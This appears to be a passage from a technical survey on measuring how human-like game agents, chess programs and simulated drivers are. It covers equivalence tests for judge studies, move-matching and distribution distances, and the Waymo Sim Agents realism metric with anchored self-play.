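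Milani and colleagues' rule is easier to pass with fewer judges. They repeated their calculation with 50 of the 92 judges at a time, to match the other two studies, and the agent passed in all 100 repetitions. This check adds little, because reducing the number of judges made passing easier. The better evidence that the rule is not too easy to pass is that both older agents failed it with 50 judges.

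An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that judges can't tell the agent from a person. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest departure from 50% accuracy that would be too small to matter. With a margin of ten percentage points, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that accuracy is 60% or more and one against the hypothesis that it is 40% or less. A researcher who can reject both at the 5% level can conclude that accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for accuracy fits inside that range gives the same answer. The lower limit matters because judges who reliably pick the agent as the human can also tell the two apart.

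Lakens's sample-size formula, adapted to one set of judgments compared with 50%, is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin².

Reaching 80% power takes 215 judgments with a ten-point margin and 857 with a five-point margin, assuming the judges' true accuracy is 50%. If it were 52%, showing that they were within five points of chance would take about 1,700 judgments.

The two kinds of test answer different questions, so all four combinations of results are possible:

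| Judgments | Judges right | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Within 10 points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 35% to 65% | no | not shown |
| 215 | 50% | 45% to 56% | no | yes |
| 215 | 60% | 55% to 65% | yes | not shown |
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% to 57% | yes | yes |

The evidence that the agent is hard to spot is much better in the last row than in the first, yet the agent in the first row would pass the usual test and the one in the last row would fail it.

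Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no formula supplies it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend asking what size of difference would change a decision, then stating the chosen margin and justifying it. A game studio might accept a margin of ten points for a character that players only glimpse in a crowd, but want a much smaller one for an opponent they face for hours.

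Researchers can also report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in studying what language models can report about their own computation. For the chess experiment, that margin is about 17 percentage points, assuming the games are independent. The data are consistent with players calling the human "human" 17 points more often than Maia, but also with their calling Maia "human" 13 points more often than the human. Maia may well be as convincing as a person at its level, but 48 games against each are too few to establish that.

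*BEAGLE* (2026), which presents a system that simulates students' work, includes an equivalence test. In the study, 71 people made 852 judgments about whether work was real or simulated. They were right 52.8% of the time, just short of significantly better than chance. The equivalence test checked whether their ability to tell the two apart was below a set limit, equivalent to about 56% accuracy for a judge who favours neither answer. The result was narrowly significant (p = 0.038). The calculation appears to treat all 852 judgments as independent, although each person made twelve on average. If some people were much better at the task than others, the true uncertainty would be larger and the result might not hold.

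Independence is a bigger problem in the navigation test. Its 92 judges made 552 judgments, well over the 215 in the example, but like Devlin and colleagues' judges, they all saw the same few pairs of clips. If judgments of the same pair correlate at only 0.1, the 552 judgments give as much information about how judges would do on new clips as about 552 / (1 + 91 × 0.1), or 55, independent ones. The test would need more clips to improve on this, since adding judges would hardly help.

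The interval of "50% to 50%" is also less exact than it looks, because with six pairs a judge can score 50% or 67% but nothing in between. If every judge had a 55% chance of being right on each pair, more than half would probably get three or fewer right, and the median would usually still be exactly 50%. With a 60% chance, the median would more often be 67%. The result is decent evidence that judges were not much better than chance on these clips. Average accuracy, with an interval that allowed for the small number of clips, would have shown how close to chance they were.

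### Are surface cues the wrong thing to measure?

A larger sample can't help if judges are looking at the wrong things. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has argued that a Turing test measures the observer's reaction to a machine rather than the machine's behaviour. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) replies that a whole jury decides the result, so no single judge's quirks can settle it. A jury can cancel out individual quirks, but not beliefs that most of its members share. If most people think that machines move jerkily, an agent can gain votes by moving smoothly, whatever else it does.

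The navigation agent shows that passing may not require choosing routes as people do. None of its three added penalties concerned where people choose to go, and it still learned its routes by trying to reach the goal quickly. Judges saw only a few seconds of each run. An agent like this could take the same route to a given container every time, while people vary theirs, and a judge who watched one clip could not detect this.

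For entertainment, this may not matter. Milani and colleagues wanted characters that keep players immersed in the game, and immersion depends on what players see on the screen. If nothing looks wrong, it makes no difference whether the agent learned from recordings or from penalties. They even suggest giving players different characters to match each player's idea of how humans move. That is a sensible way to please players, but it would be a strange way to measure resemblance to people, since the same agent would count as more or less human-like depending on who was watching.

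Even in a game, clips of a few seconds test only part of what players will see. A player who meets a character every evening can notice that it always takes the same path, or can block its way to see what it does. Milani and colleagues mention that an interactive test could add the chance to interrupt an agent.

The entertainment defence also doesn't apply to other uses of the same agents, such as finding faults in a game before people play it. A testing agent has to go where players go. If some players wander behind a building and fall through the floor, an agent that runs smoothly along the shortest path won't find the hole, even if every judge takes it for a person.

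## Do a game agent's choices and timing match human statistics?

Researchers can measure human-likeness without judges by putting an agent in situations that recorded players faced and counting how often it makes the same choice. They can also compare distributions, over many runs, of where the agent and the players go, how long they wait and how often they make mistakes.

An agent can often agree with individual players' moves and still fail to match how often people choose each move. Suppose that in some chess position, 60% of players capture a pawn, 30% retreat a knight and 10% blunder away their queen. An agent that always captures the pawn agrees with a randomly chosen player 60% of the time, though it never makes the other two moves. An agent that picks each move with exactly the human probability agrees only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

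| Agent | Makes the player's move | Total variation distance from players | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always captures the pawn | 60% | 0.4 | never |
| Copies the human probabilities | 46% | 0 | 10% |

An agent that perfectly copies human play, including its variation and errors, can match single human choices less often than an agent that never varies or errs. An agent can also match the overall statistics but predict single choices poorly. If every player attacks in the same half of positions and defends in the other half, an agent that tosses a coin each time will attack as often as people do on average, but it will make the human choice in only about half the positions.

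### How often chess programs pick the human move

Chess suits the comparison of single choices because websites store every position, the move played, the players' ratings and the time on the clock. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a program's favourite move is the one the human played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used it to test Maia, the imitator that later passed for human about as often as a real person in Eisma and colleagues' experiment. They trained nine versions by behaviour cloning, each on 12 million games from one band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. (The average rating on Lichess, the site the games came from, was 1525.)

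The best version matched 52.9% of human moves. Versions of Stockfish limited in how many moves ahead they could look matched 33% to 41%. Leela, an engine trained by self-play, matched at most 46%.

The strongest versions of Stockfish tested were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every rating, including players they would easily beat, so weakening the engine did not make it play more like weak players. An engine can therefore win as often as a weak player without choosing the same moves. This fits Eisma and colleagues' explanation of why people found low-level Stockfish strange.

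*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions of Maia with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three skill groups, it matched 53.25% of human moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single version of Maia. Move matching counts only the model's top choice. Perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gave to the move the human played, improved more, falling from 4.67 to 4.07. A model lowers its perplexity by spreading probability across moves the way people do, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely moves.

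Tang and colleagues also checked whether the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating. It did in 27% of sampled positions for Maia-2, but in only 1% for the original Maia models. The original models were trained separately for each rating level, so they could predict that players at one level would find a move, those at the next would miss it, and those above would find it again.

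### What would another human score?

In *CogniPlay*, Rautureau and Piette (2025) point out that Maia's results lack an estimate of the highest possible score, and suggest deriving one from how consistent the human data are. A score of 100% is impossible because players of similar skill often choose different moves.

In the invented position, two players choose the same move 46% of the time, which is the human-to-human baseline. The ceiling for any predictor is 60%, the share of players who choose the most common move. An agent that scored 55% would agree with players more often than they agree with each other, but would still fall short of the best possible prediction. Without estimates of both figures for real games, we can't tell whether 53% is nearly perfect or mediocre.

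Estimating these statistics requires positions that many people have faced. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that hundreds of players had reached, but used them to predict mistakes. Such positions probably occur early in games, so agreement there may be a poor guide to agreement later.

A second problem is that large differences in play can leave move matching almost unchanged. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million fast games to predict the next move, the player's thinking time and the winner. Allie's favourite move was the human move in 55.7% of positions, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same test. Several versions then played people on Lichess:

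| Version of Allie | Moves matched | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Picks moves at random with the predicted probabilities | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Always plays its favourite move | 55.7% | 2260 |
| Looks ahead, for longer where people would think longer | 55.9% | 2528 |

The first two versions have the same accuracy because the test considers only the top-ranked move, even if the agent would play a different one. Both ran at a setting of about 2500 against these opponents, so the 124-point gap comes mainly from always choosing the top-ranked move. The version that looks ahead was almost 400 points stronger than the first but matched only 0.2 percentage points more moves overall, though it matched noticeably better for players rated 2300 and above.

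### Thinking time and resignation

Players also differ from engines in how long they take to move and when they give up. Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with people's actual times, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together. Allie's predictions also tend to be too short, which correlation doesn't measure. An agent that took a third as long as people on every move would still score 1.

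Zhang and colleagues trained the time prediction to minimise squared error, which pushes it towards the average. If half the players recapture after one second and the other half think for nine, the prediction with the lowest error is five seconds, even though no player takes five seconds.

Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. The second figure is per position, so a game with 40 decisions would have an average of 0.04 unwarranted resignations, or at most about one game in 25 would end this way. That is good agreement, though an unwarranted resignation could still lose a game that would have been drawn.

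People who played Allie complained that it sometimes thought for too long when only one move made sense, and that it blundered late in games. Zhang and colleagues found the second complaint puzzling, because Allie matches human moves more often towards the end of a game. They suggest that knowing they faced a bot may have influenced the players. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy test left out every move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when many late blunders happen.

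### What happens when the model can't see the clock

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the same moves, because players short of time may move almost at random. Dziwniel and Lu studied what such tests miss in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026). They trained two nearly identical networks by behaviour cloning on 1.8 billion positions. One network received both players' remaining time, the game's time limits and the time spent on recent moves, while the other received zeros instead.

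| | Humans | Sees the clock | Can't see the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves matched, all positions | | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Moves matched, under 5% of time left | | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Blunders, under 5% of time left | 11.6% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Average thinking time, under 5% of time left | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The two networks differ by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy, but in time trouble the network without a clock is clearly unlike people. It blunders too rarely, and a bot that used its timing would sit thinking while its opponent rushed. Time-trouble positions make up 3.2% of the test set, so the 2.45-point difference in accuracy there adds only about 0.08 points to the overall difference.

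Dziwniel and Lu also used an engine to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 per move with plenty of time and 136 with almost none. The network without the clock as an input lost slightly more than people did with plenty of time and 14.9 less with almost none, because it had learned one policy averaged over relaxed and hurried players.

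The difference might have come from the positions, since time trouble usually arises late in a game. To check, the researchers kept the positions the same and gave the first network clock readings showing plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%, which is strong evidence that it was using the clock. However, the results on blunders and timing come from a single training run for each network, and nobody has yet played against either network in a blinded test.

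### Measuring differences in timing and movement

Total variation distance is a poor measure for waiting times because it penalizes a wait that is one second too long as much as one that is a minute too long. Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, accounts for the size of the error. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

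Suppose people wait one second half the time and three seconds the other half. To match them, an agent that always waits two seconds would need half its waits shortened by one second and half lengthened by one second, so its distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent that waits one second half the time and eleven seconds the other half would need only its longer waits shortened, by eight seconds each, so its distance is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Total variation ranks them the other way round, at 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second, because the first never waits exactly as long as any person does.

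Movement adds a further difficulty, because two players can take the same path at slightly different times. Dynamic time warping allows for this. It pairs every moment of one recording with one or more moments of the other, keeping both in order, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a person walking down a corridor is at positions 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 in five successive seconds:

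| Agent | Positions | Second by second | Dynamic time warping | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off a second early | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Turns back halfway | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Walks the other way | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A second-by-second comparison scores the agent that set off early nearly as badly as the one that turned back. Dynamic time warping separates them clearly, but it would also fail to penalize an agent for reacting faster than any person could. Wasserstein distance, applied here to the positions without their order, gives a perfect score to the agent that walked the wrong way.

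*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether a simulated body can copy recorded motions. It adds Wasserstein distance to a strict step-by-step test so that slightly mistimed motions can still count as similar.

Researchers can keep the order by treating each whole path as one item and measuring the distance between paths, as *MIMIC-D* (2025) does for robots that learn to coordinate from demonstrations. It uses the Fréchet distance, which aligns two paths much as dynamic time warping does but takes the largest remaining gap instead of the sum. The choice of distance does not always matter. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for copying recorded body movements, all three path measures ranked the simulated robots almost identically. However, those robots had all been rewarded for following the recordings closely, so they had less room to differ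 than players who choose their own routes.

### Professional movement in Counter-Strike

In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied Wasserstein distance to a team shooter. They trained a network by behaviour cloning on 123 hours of professional play on one map. Every eighth of a second, the network outputs each player's direction, speed and whether to jump. Hand-written rules control aiming and firing, so the bot imitates people only in how it moves.

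In the test, one team guards a bomb for 40 seconds while the other tries to defuse it. The researchers took 1,430 starting situations from professional games and let one kind of bot play everyone on both teams. They compared the clone with the bot that ships with the game and with a bot whose movement rules a skilled player had spent months writing. These are the distances from human play, which can be compared only within a row:

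| Statistic | Clone | Rule-written bot | Game's own bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where players spend time | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where kills happen | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survive | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Fifteen people, from novices to players of the highest rank, also watched overhead clips and ranked them by how well the movement matched what they expected of humans. Recordings of real players came first, followed by the clone, the rule-written bot and the game's own bot. Of the three bots, the game's own had the most human survival times, even though viewers ranked it least human. Durst and colleagues attribute the clone's poor match on survival times to periods of passive play, which kept some players alive for too long.

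They also counted patterns that experienced players recognise, such as attackers approaching from different directions at once. The clone's counts were off by 27% for the attacking team and 13% for the defenders, compared with 42% to 87% for the other bots. These counts are harder to match by accident than time spent in each place, because several players have to be in the right places at the same time.

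Experts still noticed the clone jittering back and forth and checking areas it had already cleared. This is likely because the network's input includes only the current state of the game, so it has no record of where it has just looked. Durst and colleagues had removed past states because including them made the clone's positions less human, a problem similar to the *Game-TARS* model learning to repeat its last action. The rechecking would barely show up on a map of where players spend time, since the map doesn't record the order of visits.

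The comparison doesn't report a distance between two sets of human play, so it is unclear how human-like a distance of 8.2 is. Two sets of professional rounds would also differ from each other, and the distance between them is the fair target for a bot.

Later work on the game has measured the simulator as well as its players. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment to Facilitate Strategic Multi-Agent Planning Research* (2025) presents DECOY, a simplified version of the game in which players move between fixed points and a trained model generates the damage from shots. For common weapons and parts of the body, the average Wasserstein distance between the generated and real damage distributions was 9.87 health points on a 100-point scale. The researchers tested movement by replaying professionals' recorded paths. Because the paths came from people, this test can show that the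 simulator reproduces human movement reasonably well, but not that an agent would choose the same paths.

### Copying one player instead of the average

The Counter-Strike bot learned from the combined play of 2,292 professionals. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) instead tried to copy individual players in a simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game, in which two teams of four take turns to move and attack on a small grid. Six participants each played five rounds against a scripted enemy, and the researchers trained one agent on each person's recordings. Each agent began with behaviour cloning, then earned rewards for defeating enemies, winning, and taking actions that a second network could not tell from the participant's.

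Each agent later played against its own participant and one of six others, who served as a control group. This comparison is useful because a good copy should resemble its own player more than it resembles someone else. The agents generally moved about as much as the players they had learned from, and three matched especially well. Two of the others moved less than their players, and one moved considerably more. But the agents rarely attacked, and they missed the favourable attacks their players had made.

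Smid and colleagues suggest that training was too short and that the scripted enemy was so strong that participants often retreated while being recorded. Attacking is also harder to learn, since the agent has to pick both a reachable square and a target within range of it. When the agent chose an impossible attack, the program could turn it into a move. The opponents may also have mattered, because participants had faced an enemy that attacked whenever it could, while the agents faced people, who could keep their distance.

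The match in movement is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted moves without comparing where the units went. Some participants recognised their own retreating style in the agent, but a member of the control group also said the enemy was using his or her earlier strategy, even though it had learned from another person.

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between averages and individuals outside games. The researchers recorded the days of five office workers and had language models simulate them. The simulations that drew on statistics from the recordings came closest to the real share of time spent on each activity. But the version based most fully on those statistics switched activities 38 more times a day than the real workers, who switched about 27 times. Its days were also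 too alike, with an average difference between two days of the same person of 0.018, compared with 0.097 in reality.

Cheng and colleagues compared simulated and real workers on 13 measures both individually and after averaging the workers together, and the simulations looked more accurate after averaging on all 13. Five workers in one office are too few to show how large this effect usually is, but the reason for it applies to games too. If an agent is too cautious when it imitates one player and too bold when it imitates another, the two errors cancel in the average.

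## Do simulated drivers match human driving statistics?

Companies that build self-driving cars test new software in simulators first, and these tests are only useful if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Developers can replay recorded traffic, but a recorded driver follows the same path whatever the self-driving car does, and will run into the back of it if it brakes earlier than the car in the recording did. Simulated drivers that follow simple hand-written rules tend to give way too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that the self-driving car company Waymo launched to encourage simulated drivers that fall between these two extremes.

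### How the challenge scores a simulator

Each scene comes from a Waymo car's recording of surrounding traffic. Entrants receive a map and about one second of movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They then simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, and each simulation must run in closed loop, in steps of a tenth of a second. One model must control the Waymo car and a separate model must control everyone else, so that developers could later put new driving software into the same traffic.

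Entrants upload the movements rather than their software, so the organisers had to check whether each team had followed these rules by reading its report. One of the top entries in 2023 planned two seconds at a time.

Only one real future exists for each scene, so the organisers cannot compare two full distributions. Instead, they estimate how probable the simulator made the things that the people actually did. They do this for nine measures:

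- movement: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- interaction: distance to the nearest object, time until a collision with the vehicle ahead at current speeds, and whether a collision happened
- map: distance to the edge of the road, and whether the road user left the road

For each road user, the scoring program pools the simulated values from all 32 rollouts into a histogram. It adds 0.1 to the count in every bin, so that no value has a probability of zero. It then looks up the probability p(x_t) of the real person's value at each moment t, and averages the logarithms over all T moments:

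m = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(x_t)]

Suppose a real driver waits at a junction for four seconds and then drives slowly for four, which makes 40 moments stopped and 40 moments slow. Across the 32 rollouts, the simulated driver is stopped 50% of the time, slow 40% and fast 10%. Ignoring the tiny effect of the added 0.1, the speed component is

m = exp[(40 ln 0.5 + 40 ln 0.4) / 80] = √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45.

If the simulator had reproduced the driver's movements exactly in every rollout, the histogram would be half stopped and half slow, and the component would still be only 0.5. A simulated driver who drove first and stopped afterwards would also get 0.5, because the histogram doesn't record the order of events.

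Collisions and leaving the road each count at most once per rollout. If the real driver did not collide and the simulated driver collides in two of the 32 rollouts, the collision component is 30.1/32.2, or about 0.93.

The realism score is a weighted average of the components over all N scenes, where m_ij is component j in scene i and the weights w_j add up to 1:

realism = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_j m_ij

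In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other measure.

This scoring method rewards variety, unlike the move-matching test in chess. In tests by Montali and colleagues, the same prediction model scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely plan in all 32 rollouts and 0.421 when it drew plans according to their probabilities.

### Leading scores from 2023 to 2026

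In 2023, simulated road users that moved at random scored 0.155, and ones that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287. The winning entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical maximum because a simulator that copied the recorded future got that score.

Later scores are higher, partly because the metric changed. In December 2023 the organisers corrected how they detect collisions and road departures, which raised most scores (the figures above include this correction). The original results remain on a separate leaderboard, Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several methods under both the 2023 and 2024 metrics. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version added a measure of running red lights and measured time to collision only for vehicles.

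| Method | 2023 metric | 2024 metric | 2025 metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 0.645 | 0.730 | |
| SMART | 0.659 | 0.759 | |
| KiGRAS | | 0.760 | |
| SMART-R1 | | | 0.786 |

MVTE's score rose by 0.085 solely because the metric changed. SMART's lead over MVTE also grew, from 0.014 to 0.029, so the size of an improvement depends on the metric version. Scores are comparable only within a column.

The 2025 figure comes from Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party list of results. SMART-R1 dates from September 2025, and the best entry from January 2026 scored 0.785, so the top score hardly changed over those months.

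SMART is an imitation model that works much like a language model. Every half-second, it picks each road user's next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, based on the map and everyone's past positions.

### Why a driver without faults scores badly

In the essay *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse argues that a high score on the metric is not always desirable. In the version Cornelisse examined, collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and the four movement measures make up only a fifth. Cornelisse also trains driving agents that score lower than SMART, but others can repeat the experiments behind the argument.

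Cornelisse made 32 copies of recorded human driving that contained no collisions or road departures, and the copies scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every copy lowered the score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed the score, because the metric only measures whether each copy contains at least one collision.

The recordings also contain errors. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the human trajectories registered as collisions and 16.3% as leaving the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. To get the best score, a simulator has to reproduce these errors too. An imaginary driver that moved exactly like the people in the recordings, but never registered a collision or a road departure, scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

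This is a serious problem for anyone using the score to choose a driver for a real car, but the challenge was designed to test simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues point out that real people do crash, so entrants who filter out collisions may be removing part of human behaviour. One entry discarded any simulated future with a collision and sampled another. This could also remove crashes caused by the self-driving software under test, making that software look safer than it is. A traffic simulator should therefore include some crashes, and these should be crashes that people really have rather than tracking errors.

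### Self-play with a little human driving

An agent can also learn to drive by self-play, where copies of the same policy control all the cars and improve by trial and error. The copies learn to avoid hitting each other, but nothing makes them drive like people. They may settle on driving on the wrong side of the road, or pass closer to each other than people find comfortable.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) added a penalty to self-play training for straying from a behaviour-cloned policy, which was trained on 30 minutes of human driving. They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, where the agent controlled one randomly chosen vehicle and the others replayed recorded human driving. Agents trained without the penalty collided in 27.3% of runs, and agents trained with it collided in 14.7%. The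 behaviour-cloned policy collided in 14.4% of runs but reached its destination in only 44%, compared with 76% for the agents trained with the penalty. The paper's headline results, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, come from the 200 training scenes with the agent controlling every vehicle.

Their simulator was slow, which limited training to 140 million steps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a much faster one and trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Training has two stages:

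1. They train a network by behaviour cloning on recordings of the Waymo car itself, with an expert human driver at the wheel. The smallest useful amount was 200 scenes of nine seconds, or 30 minutes. They then freeze this network, which they call the anchor.
2. They train a new policy from scratch by self-play. Each agent receives a destination, which is the place where the recorded road user ended up. It earns 1 point for reaching it and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for differing from the anchor.

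The quantity they minimise is

L = L_RL + λ · E_o[KL(anchor(·|o) ‖ policy(·|o))],

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, o is an observation, and λ is 0.075. Suppose that at some junction the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, while the policy does each half the time. The divergence is 0.368, as for the Minecraft agent that sheltered half the time, so this moment adds 0.075 × 0.368, or about 0.028, to the loss.

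Unlike the behaviour-cloning objective, this penalty is averaged over the situations the policy reaches during self-play, so it also applies when the policy drifts into unusual positions. However, the anchor was trained on few such positions, so its predictions of what a person would do there may be poor.

The anchor drives poorly. Among replayed human drivers, the 30-minute version reached its destination without a collision or road departure in 37% of runs. The policy trained with it did so in 97%, so it adopts the anchor's driving style but avoids most of its failures.

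### Realism and collisions rank the agents differently

Cornelisse and colleagues compared anchored self-play with plain self-play and with a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset and then fine-tuned in closed loop. They used 10,000 scenes that none of the agents had trained on. In one test, the agent drove the Waymo car while all other road users followed their recorded movements, and in the other, it controlled every road user.

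| | SMART | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving used | 52 days | none | 30 minutes |
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Among replayed humans: reached destination safely | 65% | 97% | 97% |
| Among replayed humans: any collision | 4.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Among replayed humans: at-fault collision | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Among replayed humans: left the road | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
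| Controlling everyone: any collision | 6.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Controlling everyone: left the road | 53.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards it. With an anchor trained on three hours of driving, the at-fault rate was 0.6%.

SMART matched human statistics best but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored agent. Plain self-play had the lowest realism score and the most at-fault collisions, so lower realism does not always come with fewer collisions. Training the anchor on more than 30 minutes of data did not improve the realism score, which Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the anchor's limited quality.

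The comparison is somewhat unfair to SMART, which has to predict where a driver is going, while the other agents are given the destination. This alone could explain much of SMART's low success rate, and it might also explain some of its collisions. If the recorded driver turned right and SMART goes straight, it may cross the path of traffic that had no reason to stop.

Anchoring also slowed the agents down. Training discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a policy earns more by arriving early. Plain self-play agents finished in 38 steps on average, which reduced a one-point reward to 0.68 points. Anchored agents took 64 steps, which reduced it to 0.53. Anchored agents stayed closer to the human driver's position along the route, with an average difference of 5.6 metres, compared with 13.3 metres for plain agents. They also kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions in the videos that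 Cornelisse and colleagues reviewed.

The anchored agent's crashes were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the impact changed the agent's velocity, which is closely related to the risk of injury. The average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, and the largest from 14.80 to 7.36. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

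Lower speeds make this result plausible, but the 2.0% corresponds to a single collision, which is too few to estimate how often the agent would have a severe crash. One of the 62 collisions listed for that agent would also be 1.6%, not 2.0%. All the percentages reported for it fit a total of 51, so the severity analysis seems to leave some collisions out.

The anchored agent's advantage over SMART in at-fault collisions nearly disappears in difficult traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed those of other road users most often, and ran each ten times. Anchored agents trained on the most scenes had at-fault rates of 2.1% to 3.0%, depending on how much human driving their anchor was trained on, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues write that the anchored agents kept the same margin over both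 alternatives, but their figures support this only for plain self-play.

The claim that 30 minutes of human data is enough leaves out the self-play scenes, which took their maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings. Such information is cheaper to collect than complete driving recordings, but the agent still learns from it where real people start and where they go. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14%.

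### Why SMART left the road so often

SMART left the road in 53.5% of cases when it controlled every agent, but in 1.1% when it controlled only the Waymo car and the other agents replayed recorded human behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain the gap. Compounding errors are an obvious possible cause, since one badly placed car can push others into situations that SMART never saw in training.

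More training data hardly reduced how often SMART's simulated drivers left the road when it controlled everyone, which suggests that driving errors were not the main cause of these departures. Versions trained on ten minutes of driving left the road 55.8% of the time, barely more than the version trained on 52 days. For the Waymo car alone, the same increase in data reduced the rate from 18.6% to 1.1%.

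The cause may therefore lie in the other road users or in how the test counts them. The test counts a departure whenever the box around a road user touches a road edge, and Cornelisse found that real people in the recordings often do this too. The boxes around pedestrians and parked cars might overlap an edge without anyone driving badly. Self-play agents had an incentive to avoid touching an edge because they lost a point for it, while SMART learned from recordings in which it happens often. The 53.5% is weak evidence that SMART drives off the road half the time. Its 6.1% collision rate in the same test is easier to interpret, and is still much higher than the 0.2% for anchored self-play.

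### What short scenes and replayed humans leave out

Replayed human drivers can't brake, swerve or wave someone through in response to the agent. An agent that waits a moment longer than the recorded driver did may be hit by a car that would have stopped in real life. Excluding collisions judged not to be the agent's fault solves part of this problem, but it can also leave out collisions the agent caused by braking hard for no reason.

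The exclusion affects the results considerably. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6% for plain self-play and 1.3% for anchored self-play. Replayed traffic hit the anchored agent about twice as often, perhaps because that agent drove more slowly and spent longer in each scene. A live test would show whether people find that caution easy to deal with or irritating.

Agents can also learn to do well specifically against replays. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among replayed humans instead of copies of themselves. In the replay test, these agents had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than those of agents trained with anchored self-play, but their rates were 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among their own copies.

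Anchoring helped less when other cars could respond. In the 200 difficult scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues also tried traffic that follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to keep a safe gap. With this traffic, the 30-minute anchor lowered the at-fault rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, compared with a drop from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed humans. They acknowledge that both kinds of traffic are stand-ins for people and that it is still unknown how well the results carry over to real roads.

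Entrants in the Waymo challenge simulate everyone instead of replaying recordings, but the challenge compares their traffic only with how people responded to the self-driving car's recorded behavior. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list two further requirements for traffic simulators. Simulated people should still respond realistically when the self-driving car does something new, and the simulation should stay stable over long periods. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the first requirement by putting driving software that entrants don't control into their simulated traffic.

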